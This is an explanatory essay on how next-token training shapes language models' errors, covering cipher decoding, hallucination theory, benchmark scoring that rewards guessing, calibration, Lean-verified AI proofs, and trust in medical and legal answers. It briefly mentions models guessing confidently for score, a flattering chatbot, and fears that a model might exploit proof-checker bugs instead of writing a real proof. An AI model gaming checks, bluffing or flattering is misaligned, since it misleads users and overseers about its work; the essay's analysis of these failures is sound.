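A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The version with a shift of 13, called rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. Decoding it is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter whether the hidden message is a common sort of sentence or a strange one. McCoy and colleagues predicted that for language models it would matter, and they explained why using Bayes' rule:

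P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second how likely that answer is as a piece of text. If the network decodes perfectly, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, and the second makes no difference. If it is unsure about some letters, the second factor can decide the result. One message in their tests contained the invented name "Annathon", which GPT-4 decoded as "Annabeth". Suppose the letters favoured "Annathon" by 3 to 2, but "Annabeth" was 20 times as common in text. The odds of the right name would be 3/2 × 1/20, or 3 to 40, a probability of only 7%. (The team doesn't claim that the network carries out this calculation, only that its errors should look as if it did.)

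To test the prediction, the team took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped in less likely words, and then shuffled the words to make very unlikely sequences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a larger effect from the same research. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

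GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a sample of 1,000 words, so its failures with ciphers don't come from an inability to break tokens into letters. Favouring likely text is sensible when the evidence is unclear, as when people read bad handwriting. It causes errors with ciphers because the evidence is clear and the network uses it poorly.

GPT-4 was also much better at rot-13 than at the same cipher with a shift of two, which is about 60 times rarer on the internet. The explanation is more ordinary, since almost anything that learns from examples does worse with fewer of them.

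McCoy and colleagues left the effects of fine-tuning for later work, and they claimed only that unlikely answers are harder for language models, not impossible. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. They report that it decoded 92% of the likeliest messages and 47% of the least likely. It did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the team made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens to reach an unlikely answer. Training for reasoning had weakened the effect without removing it, as one would expect if both this training and next-token prediction had shaped the model.

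#### Rare, or just difficult?

Later tests make it harder to say how much of this comes from the frequency of text. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift cipher had produced each one. A random string is no evidence for any shift, yet every model clearly preferred some shifts to others. These preferences also differed between models, so each cipher's popularity on the web is unlikely to explain them fully.

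*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no more than about 11% in any of five deliberately awkward languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single symbol. By one count of public projects, Python is about 340 times as common as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as common as the rarest of the five. But because the languages are so awkward, the models might have struggled even with plenty of examples.

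A second study helps to separate the effects of rarity and difficulty. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems to six coding agents, language models that could run and correct their programs any number of times. All six did better in Whitespace, a language made of spaces, tabs and line breaks, than in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has 16 times as many public projects. Difficulty therefore seems to have mattered more than rarity for these agents. But no model in the first study solved any problem in Whitespace, so rarity may matter more when a model has little chance to test and correct its programs.

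### Stating rare facts wrongly

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A plausible false statement like this is called a hallucination. Their explanation of hallucinations assumes error-free training text, so it doesn't depend on models copying falsehoods.

The argument compares generating statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. We can use a language model as the judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

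rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

The model can misclassify a statement in two ways. It may give a false statement a probability above the threshold, and will then sometimes generate it, or it may give a true statement a probability below the threshold. If δ is small, the probability missing from such true statements can't all have moved above the threshold, so most of it must belong to other statements below the threshold, nearly all of which are false. The factor of two arises because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

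A question about one person's birthday has two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is about 0.005. If δ is close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays must give a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them. To estimate how many it has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala reached a similar result earlier in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*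 (2023), but they did not account for questions or for the reply "I don't know".

A model can't give the right date when it has seen too little data, but it gives a date anyway because it was trained to predict text. A biography that has reached "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date, so a good predictor of text will write "I don't know" only about as often as people do there. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be useless at predicting text.

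Predicting *one token at a time* is less clearly to blame. The forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* compares hallucination to improvised theatre, where the priority is to keep the scene going. On this view, a language model contains fragments of many models of the world and switches between them as the conversation changes. A reply to the post adds that once a model has written up to the point where a citation belongs, it can't go back and withdraw the claim. The reply suggests that choosing words by their joint probability over the next 50 tokens would mostly solve the problem.

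A model that looked ahead might invent fewer citations, but it still wouldn't know a birthday it had never learned. Kalai and colleagues prove their result for any system fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it works token by token. Their argument is therefore about training a system to match text, which is usually done through next-token prediction.

### Rewards for guessing

Another comment on the forum post blames human feedback, because raters prefer a model that attempts an answer to one that writes "idk". Kalai and colleagues make a similar complaint about the tests developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

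"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, while giving one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know". With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. The reasoning is sound for a test-taker, but it doesn't show how much the pursuit of high scores has shaped any particular model.

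Models differ greatly in how often they guess. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested each model on facts too obscure for it and measured what share of its failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. The share was 98–99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but 3–4% for the newer GPT-5 nano and mini. Both generations were first trained on next-token prediction, so the difference probably comes mostly from what OpenAI did afterwards.

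A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more false answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tested models' knowledge across many fields and measured their hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all the questions. GPT-5's rate of 81% here, compared with 3–4% for smaller related models in the other test, also suggests that hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions and instructions and shouldn't be quoted as fixed properties of a model.

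### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Pretraining pushes a language model towards calibration because, as in the Eiffel Tower example, the average loss rises if the model is more confident than the proportions in the text warrant. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that if scaling a group of probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum, and a large network should be able to learn such a simple correction.

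By contrast, training that rewards correct answers pushes a model towards always choosing the likeliest one. Suppose a model is choosing between A and B on questions where A is right 70% of the time, and it gets one point for each right answer. If it picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, it averages 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points. If it always picks A, it averages 0.7. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

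OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and the match was noticeably worse after fine-tuning. These results cover only one model, from 2023. Developers could also fine-tune with a reward that penalises misplaced confidence, so fine-tuning doesn't have to make the match worse.

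The inequality above implies that if δ is small, a pretrained model has to make some errors about facts it can't learn, so a model that never makes them can't be calibrated in this sense. Calibration about text also doesn't guarantee calibration about the world. The perfect predictor is perfectly calibrated about what people write about goldfish, but it gives "seconds", a false answer, a probability of 0.7.

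### True, or only commonly said?

A text predictor might still benefit from keeping the facts apart from what people say about them. Suppose that in a story Ana hides a letter in a drawer and her brother burns it while she is out. A network has to represent what she believes in order to predict what she says on her way home, and what happened to the letter in order to predict what she finds in the drawer. The simplest way to handle many such passages may be to keep one general representation of how things are and treat beliefs, lies and fiction as departures from it.

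This is a good reason to expect some such distinction, but it helps a predictor to represent what the *passage* presents as true, whether or not it is true. In a vampire novel, garlic repels vampires, and a predictor should represent that in much the same way as the burnt letter. In an article whose author sincerely believes the story about goldfish, treating the story as true gives better predictions than treating it as false. A network might therefore represent what counts as true in a given kind of text without marking any kind as the one that describes the actual world.

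Kalai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and others as evidence that a model's internal activity and its replies to questions about its own answers help predict whether those answers are right. It is hard to say what the internal activity represents, because on most questions the true answer is also the one people usually give and the one in which the model has most confidence. A probe trained on capital cities could succeed by detecting whether an answer is true, whether people usually give it, or how confident the model is in it.

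Misconceptions are a better test, because common opinion about them differs from the truth. For a goldfish's memory span, a probe that detects truth should favour "months", while one that detects common opinion should favour "seconds". But a probe that detects what *experts* say would also favour "months", and the researchers' own labels come from experts. The researchers could try to distinguish truth from expert opinion by using claims that experts got wrong and later corrected, provided the model had read only text from before the correction. The model would then have to infer the truth from other evidence, which may not exist.

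A signal that doesn't fully track truth can still be useful. For example, a signal that tracked only how often the model had read about a subject could warn users that its answer about an obscure person's birthday might be wrong. It would not warn them about the goldfish claim, because people repeat that claim so often.

### Better networks, search and tools

Some errors that seem to come from next-token prediction disappear when the model improves. Language models of the 1980s typically predicted each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "his mind". Such a model has to predict the next word from "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern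 models are also trained to predict the next token, but they don't make this mistake because they can use the earlier words.

Counting letters is a more recent example. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the name as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek's R1, which was trained to reason, spells the word out first and counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 was simply a poor model for this task.

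Search should help most with rare facts, because it can supply what the model never learned. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal cases rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate on code also rose slightly. The questions were meant to be hard, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these rates are not typical of today's chatbots.

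Search can also return a page that repeats a misconception. Kalai and colleagues note that models are still rewarded for guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

Language models still sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers use by name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that invented packages made up between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages mentioned by five models. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, had a rate of 3.59%. Models can easily generate plausible names because real packages follow naming conventions, but a program could check each name against a list of existing packages before anyone installed it.

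The best remedy so far for errors on unlikely strings is to have a program produce the strings. McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024 that running Python code might help, and the strongest agents that Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested found a version of this by themselves. They often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing the Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 79 of the 80 problems this way, but 29 when it had to write Brainfuck directly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 64 and 27.

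This fits the prediction from the training task, because the agents wrote in a common language and used a program to generate the code in the rare one. Sharma and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that a Brainfuck programmer has to track numbered memory cells through a long string of symbols, while a Python program can name the cells and reuse working code. Most human programmers would probably write a generator too.

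## What does designed purpose tell us about whether to trust a system?

People use plenty of things that make mistakes, so knowing a language model's typical errors doesn't settle whether to use one. People often argue that its purpose does settle this, because developers built it to predict text rather than to represent the world, so nobody should trust what it produces about the world. The strength of this argument depends partly on what "trust" means.

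### Reliance and trust

Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that, by tradition, his neighbours set their clocks by it. Annette Baier remarked in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed their trust. He had never promised to tell anyone the time. The neighbours relied on Kant, meaning they expected his walk to give them the right time. Patients who trust a doctor expect good advice, but they also expect her to answer for it. If she is careless, they can complain, sue her, or ask a regulator to stop her practising.

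A company can be held responsible for what its chatbot says, even though nobody can sue the chatbot itself. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him. Moffatt was unwise to rely on the chatbot, but he could still hold the airline to account.

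A stated purpose matters more directly to this fuller kind of trust than to reliance, because customers can hold a company to what it said its product was for.

### Evidence that nobody designed

We can rely on things that nobody built to represent the world, as tree-ring dating shows. To find out when someone felled the tree used for an old roof beam, archaeologists measure the widths of the beam's rings, then slide this sequence along a reference sequence from trees of known date until the patterns of wide and narrow rings match.

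A single ring is poor evidence. The imaginary tree described earlier, which grows a wide ring in 80% of wet years and 20% of dry ones, carries only 0.28 bits about the rain in each ring. If two such trees get the same rain, their rings for a given year are both wide or both narrow with a probability of

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Rings from different years agree half the time, so with 100 rings a wrong position should give about 50 agreements, while the right one should give about 68. The chance that any particular wrong position gives 68 or more is about 1 in 5,000. If there are 1,000 positions to try, there is still roughly a one in five chance that some wrong position does this well, so 100 rings are not quite enough. With 200 rings, the right position should give about 136 agreements, and a particular wrong one has less than a one in a million chance of matching that.

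Real specialists use exact widths and many trees, partly because a tree may add no ring in a very bad year. They can also check their dates independently. In 774 and 993, bursts of radiation from space raised the level of radioactive carbon in the air, and trees around the world absorbed it. Ulf Büntgen and colleagues looked for these jumps in wood that other researchers had already dated by its rings, and confirmed the dating of 44 tree-ring records from five continents (*Tree rings reveal globally coherent signature of cosmogenic radiocarbon events in 774 and 993 CE*, 2018).

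People can use tree rings to work out dates even though trees don't grow them for that purpose. People designed the method for reading the rings to include comparisons that catch missing ones, which makes the evidence more reliable than a casual count. Similarly, someone might design a reliable procedure for using a language model's output even if the model's only function were to predict text.

A system's designed purpose doesn't guarantee its accuracy either. A road atlas from 1990 may be the work of excellent cartographers, but it will still show a bridge that the council demolished in 2005.

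Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing in front of a fire, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but once experiments supported the ring structure, its origin in a daydream was no reason to reject it.

Before any experiments, though, a sceptic could reasonably have asked why anyone should believe an idea from a daydream. A claim's origin matters when there is no other reason to believe it, as is often the case with a chatbot's answer about an obscure regulation. So the argument from purpose isn't always a fallacy. A system's designed purpose can be a fair reason to question its reliability, even though it doesn't prove the answer wrong.

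### Reliability without understanding

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. This view, called reliabilism, explains how people can learn from their eyes without knowing how vision works. It doesn't require that anyone designed the process.

Judging a system by its reliability requires deciding which process to assess. When someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Poland, the process could be described as asking a chatbot, asking this version of it, or asking it about a European capital. These descriptions could have very different success rates. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman have argued that reliabilists have no principled answer to it. It is also a practical problem for users, who usually hear one accuracy figure for everything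 a chatbot does.

Another objection is that people may not know that a process is reliable. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose power works perfectly but who has no evidence that he has it. When Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, he is right, but BonJour thinks he isn't justified in believing it. Someone who trusts a reliable chatbot without evidence of its reliability is in a similar position.

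Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek deal with evidence of reliability in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They discuss computer simulations that are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results without such understanding, provided that they have grounds for thinking it reliable. Four kinds of evidence can supply those grounds, and a simulation of floods on a river illustrates them:

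- Verification shows that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of real floods.
- Robustness analysis finds out whether the results survive changes in the model's assumptions.
- A history of successes and failures shows how similar simulations have done before.
- Experts on rivers judge whether the model and its results make sense.

A language model does worse than a flood simulation on several of these. Programmers can verify that it computes its probabilities correctly, but nobody has equations for the true answer to every question, so verification is little evidence that its answers are true. Researchers can test robustness by rewording a question, but a model may repeat the same misconception every time. Its history is short because developers often replace their models. Validation is the most useful of the four, since researchers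 can compare a model's answers with known facts. None of this evidence depends on what the developers wanted, although somebody has to decide what counts as a right answer.

### Must a source aim at truth?

Alvin Plantinga thinks that reliability isn't enough for knowledge. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he describes a man whose brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. The belief is true, and the lesion could hardly have caused it if it were false, but the man doesn't seem to *know* it, because it is an accident that the lesion caused a true belief.

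Plantinga therefore sets four conditions for the kind of support that turns a true belief into knowledge. The person's faculties must be working properly, and the environment must suit them. The part of their design plan that produced the belief must aim at truth. And the plan must be a good one, so that beliefs it produces in this way are very likely to be true. The design plan could come from evolution or from God, though Plantinga argues for God. The third condition excludes beliefs that serve some other purpose. For example, a seriously ill woman may become convinced that she will recover because such optimism helps people survive. Her mind is working as it should, but her belief isn't knowledge, even if she does recover.

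A chatbot that flatters its users is more like this optimism than like eyesight. But Plantinga's conditions apply to the faculties of the person who forms the belief, not to everything that person consults. An archaeologist who dates a beam uses eyesight and reasoning that are aimed at truth, but the beam itself doesn't have to be. Someone who carefully studied a chatbot's record could gain knowledge from its answers in the same way.

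Ernest Sosa objected that even people may not need a design plan to know things. His example was Davidson's Swampman, a duplicate of a man created by lightning. If Swampman can see that there is a cat in front of him, his lack of a history seems irrelevant.

Plantinga also concedes, in his fourth condition, that aiming at truth is not sufficient, since an incompetent designer could aim at truth and miss. If we already know that a faculty is highly reliable, it is unclear how much we learn from the fact that it also aims at truth. The most plausible answer is that the aim makes its success less of a coincidence, and so more likely to continue. The lesion, for example, caused one true belief, but that is no reason to accept the next belief it causes.

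### What a purpose contributes

Suppose a hospital buys a program for calculating children's doses of a drug, and its makers state that it is for children weighing 10 to 40 kilograms. Given that purpose, a dangerously high dose is an error, even if the program followed its code exactly. Nurses know to report the error to the makers, who can then correct the program for every hospital that uses it. They also know from the stated range not to use it for a newborn.

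The purpose also gives the nurses some reason to rely on the program in cases they haven't seen. If it has been right for 50 children, they can expect it to be right for another child of slightly different weight, because its makers were trying to get every weight in the range right. A formula found by chance in old prescriptions might have fitted the same 50 children equally well, but the nurses would have less reason to expect it to fit the next one. The strength of this reason depends on the makers' competence, and a test on more children would be better evidence.

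In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski wants each answer to a question to be selected for its own accuracy, rather than as part of a set of answers chosen together. People who want to present a simple, coherent view tend to adjust individual statements to fit it, and he thinks this falls short of ideal honesty. But he allows that the raw information sometimes matters most. For example, researchers studying what an AI system has learned may care about whatever its internal activity reveals, whether or not training selected that activity to inform anyone.

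### Where the errors are

Imagine that a town council provides an assistant for questions about its services. The assistant answers 99% of familiar questions correctly but only 60% of unfamiliar ones, and a fifth of the questions residents ask are unfamiliar. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.912

or about 91%. If the council tested it only on familiar questions, the result would be about 99%, and a longer test of the same kind would just make the council more confident in a misleading figure. Out of 1,000 real questions, the assistant would get 88 wrong, and 80 of those would be unfamiliar ones. If half of all questions became unfamiliar, perhaps after a change in the law, its accuracy would fall to 79.5% without anyone having altered it.

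Knowing the assistant's purpose helps residents guess which questions are unfamiliar to it. If the council built it to answer questions about household waste and parking permits, residents should be wary of its answers about waste from a restaurant. Imperfect guesses still help. Suppose a careful resident recognises three-quarters of the unfamiliar questions and wrongly suspects a tenth of the familiar ones. She would telephone the council with 230 of 1,000 questions. The assistant's accuracy on the remaining 770 would be 96.5%.

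A general chatbot's stated purpose is less helpful here, because "assist with anything" doesn't exclude much. Its training is more informative. Users who know that pretraining rewards matching common text can expect trouble with rare facts and altered versions of familiar puzzles. Next-token training is therefore more useful as a guide to which answers to check than as a reason to distrust them all.

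### Proofs that a program can check

When there is a good way to check an answer, the purpose of the system that produced it hardly matters. The best examples come from mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October 2026, announced new results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the results comprised 722 manuscripts in 372 related groups and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

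OpenAI warned that some of the results might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, along with a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

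None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems can write out mathematical arguments in full. A small program called the kernel checks these proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one program to check another is not circular, because programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and these versions are unlikely to share a bug. It adds that the kernel applies strict logical rules, while an AI model works statistically. The kernel was also designed to check proofs, and it has an exact standard for what counts as an error. Mathematicians who accept a proof because the kernel has checked it are therefore relying on the kernel, which was built to get things right, rather than on the language model.

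#### Checking the right statement

A successful check covers only the statement as written in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks correct, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

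The same post reports that about 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of these cases, the code didn't state the manuscript's main theorem. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

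The written proof can also differ from the one a program has checked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem. If so, mathematicians can rely on the theorem, but those who read the paper may be studying a different proof that no program has checked.

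#### The Riemann Hypothesis

A much more thorough check followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude's help, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

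Mathematicians could rely on the result before they understood it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. The next day, 22 November, his 265-page guide to the proof for human readers still assumed 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

Checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people feared that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, though he had not seen a model do this without being asked. He wrote one of the checkers that the communities used for the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the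 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities also ran their checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Another OpenAI proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces. OpenAI claimed to have shown that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists endorsed the result after confirming that the Lean code matched the problem, although they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. But Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly rules out as a solution. Woit could be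 right even if every line of the proof is valid.

#### The manuscripts without formal proofs

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts have formal proofs. For most of the manuscripts, then, readers still have to judge the model's reliability in the ordinary way. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

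The three withdrawals are a poor guide to how many of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code contain mistakes. They amount to less than 1% of those manuscripts, but they include only mistakes that somebody found within a day. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. That would help mathematicians judge which kinds of problem are unfamiliar to the model, and so which unchecked proofs to read most carefully.

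### Medical and legal answers

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a chest pain can wait until Monday has nothing like Lean to check the answer. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. The participants could not reliably tell them apart and rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, so their own judgment would not have protected them from bad advice.

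In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues tested whether language models help people make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some people used one of three language models, and the rest used any other source they liked. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so results may differ today. But the study shows that a model's own test score can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it.

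Legal answers are partly easier to check, since anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists, but lawyers don't always check. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had researched the claim with the help of AI tools, which invented the cases, and his solicitor had relied on that research. The judges held that lawyers who use such research have a professional duty to check it, and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

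Companies also sell AI tools specifically for legal research. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), whose title refers to some vendors' advertising. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. GPT-4, a general model without access to a legal database, did worse. Designing the tools for lawyers had apparently helped, since the developers had connected them to real cases, but their answers still needed checking.

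### Does calling it an assistant invite misuse?

Ruyant thinks the trouble begins when companies present language models as assistants. He argues that this encourages people to misuse a text-prediction tool by treating it as someone who is telling them things, and so promotes uses for which the models are "fundamentally untrustworthy". He imagines a medical chatbot that introduces itself as a fictional human doctor. Patients might feel deceived and refuse to use it, and he thinks they would be right. But he argues that an "AI doctor" is just as fictional, and worse because the fiction is easier to believe. He would prefer interfaces that display the probabilities of alternative continuations and let users choose between them.

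However, misuse in Ruyant's sense doesn't imply bad results, and finding out whether people can rely on a language model's medical advice requires testing it. A map of Lisbon fails in Brussels because the two cities' streets are unrelated. Medical writing has a great deal to do with illness, so a model trained on it could give good advice even if its makers had only wanted a model of text. Displaying probabilities might not help much, because a model can give a high probability to a common misconception.

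Some evidence suggests that language models can improve medical care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an assistant based on GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. However, patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups, and OpenAI helped to run the study. The clinicians could also ignore bad suggestions, which a patient at home may be unable to recognise. The result counts against the claim that medical uses are *fundamentally* unreliable, but it doesn't show that patients can safely use a model without a clinician.

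Ruyant's argument is stronger when applied to trust in the fuller sense. The word "doctor" suggests that a licensed person takes responsibility for the advice. If no clinician has read the advice and the company disclaims responsibility for it, the name misleads patients about who is accountable for mistakes, even if the advice is usually accurate.

### Questions for a user

Someone deciding whether to act on a system's answer can ask these questions in order:

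1. **What would make the answer wrong?** A novelist who wants a convincing speech for a lawyer doesn't need the law to be right, but a tenant facing eviction does.
2. **Can I check the answer itself?** If a good check costs less than a mistake would, it is worth using, and the system's purpose then matters very little. The check has to cover the claim that matters. For example, finding that a legal case exists does not establish that it supports the tenant.
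3. **How often is the system right about questions like this, for people who use it as I do?** A high score in an exam that the model took alone is weak evidence about a worried person typing at midnight.
4. **Could this question be unfamiliar to it?** The system's stated purpose and its training are most useful here. A rule that changed last month, a very obscure fact or an altered version of a well-known problem is a reason for caution.
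5. **What would a mistake cost, and who would answer for it?** If the cost is high and nobody would answer for it, the tenant should take the question to a housing lawyer, who would.
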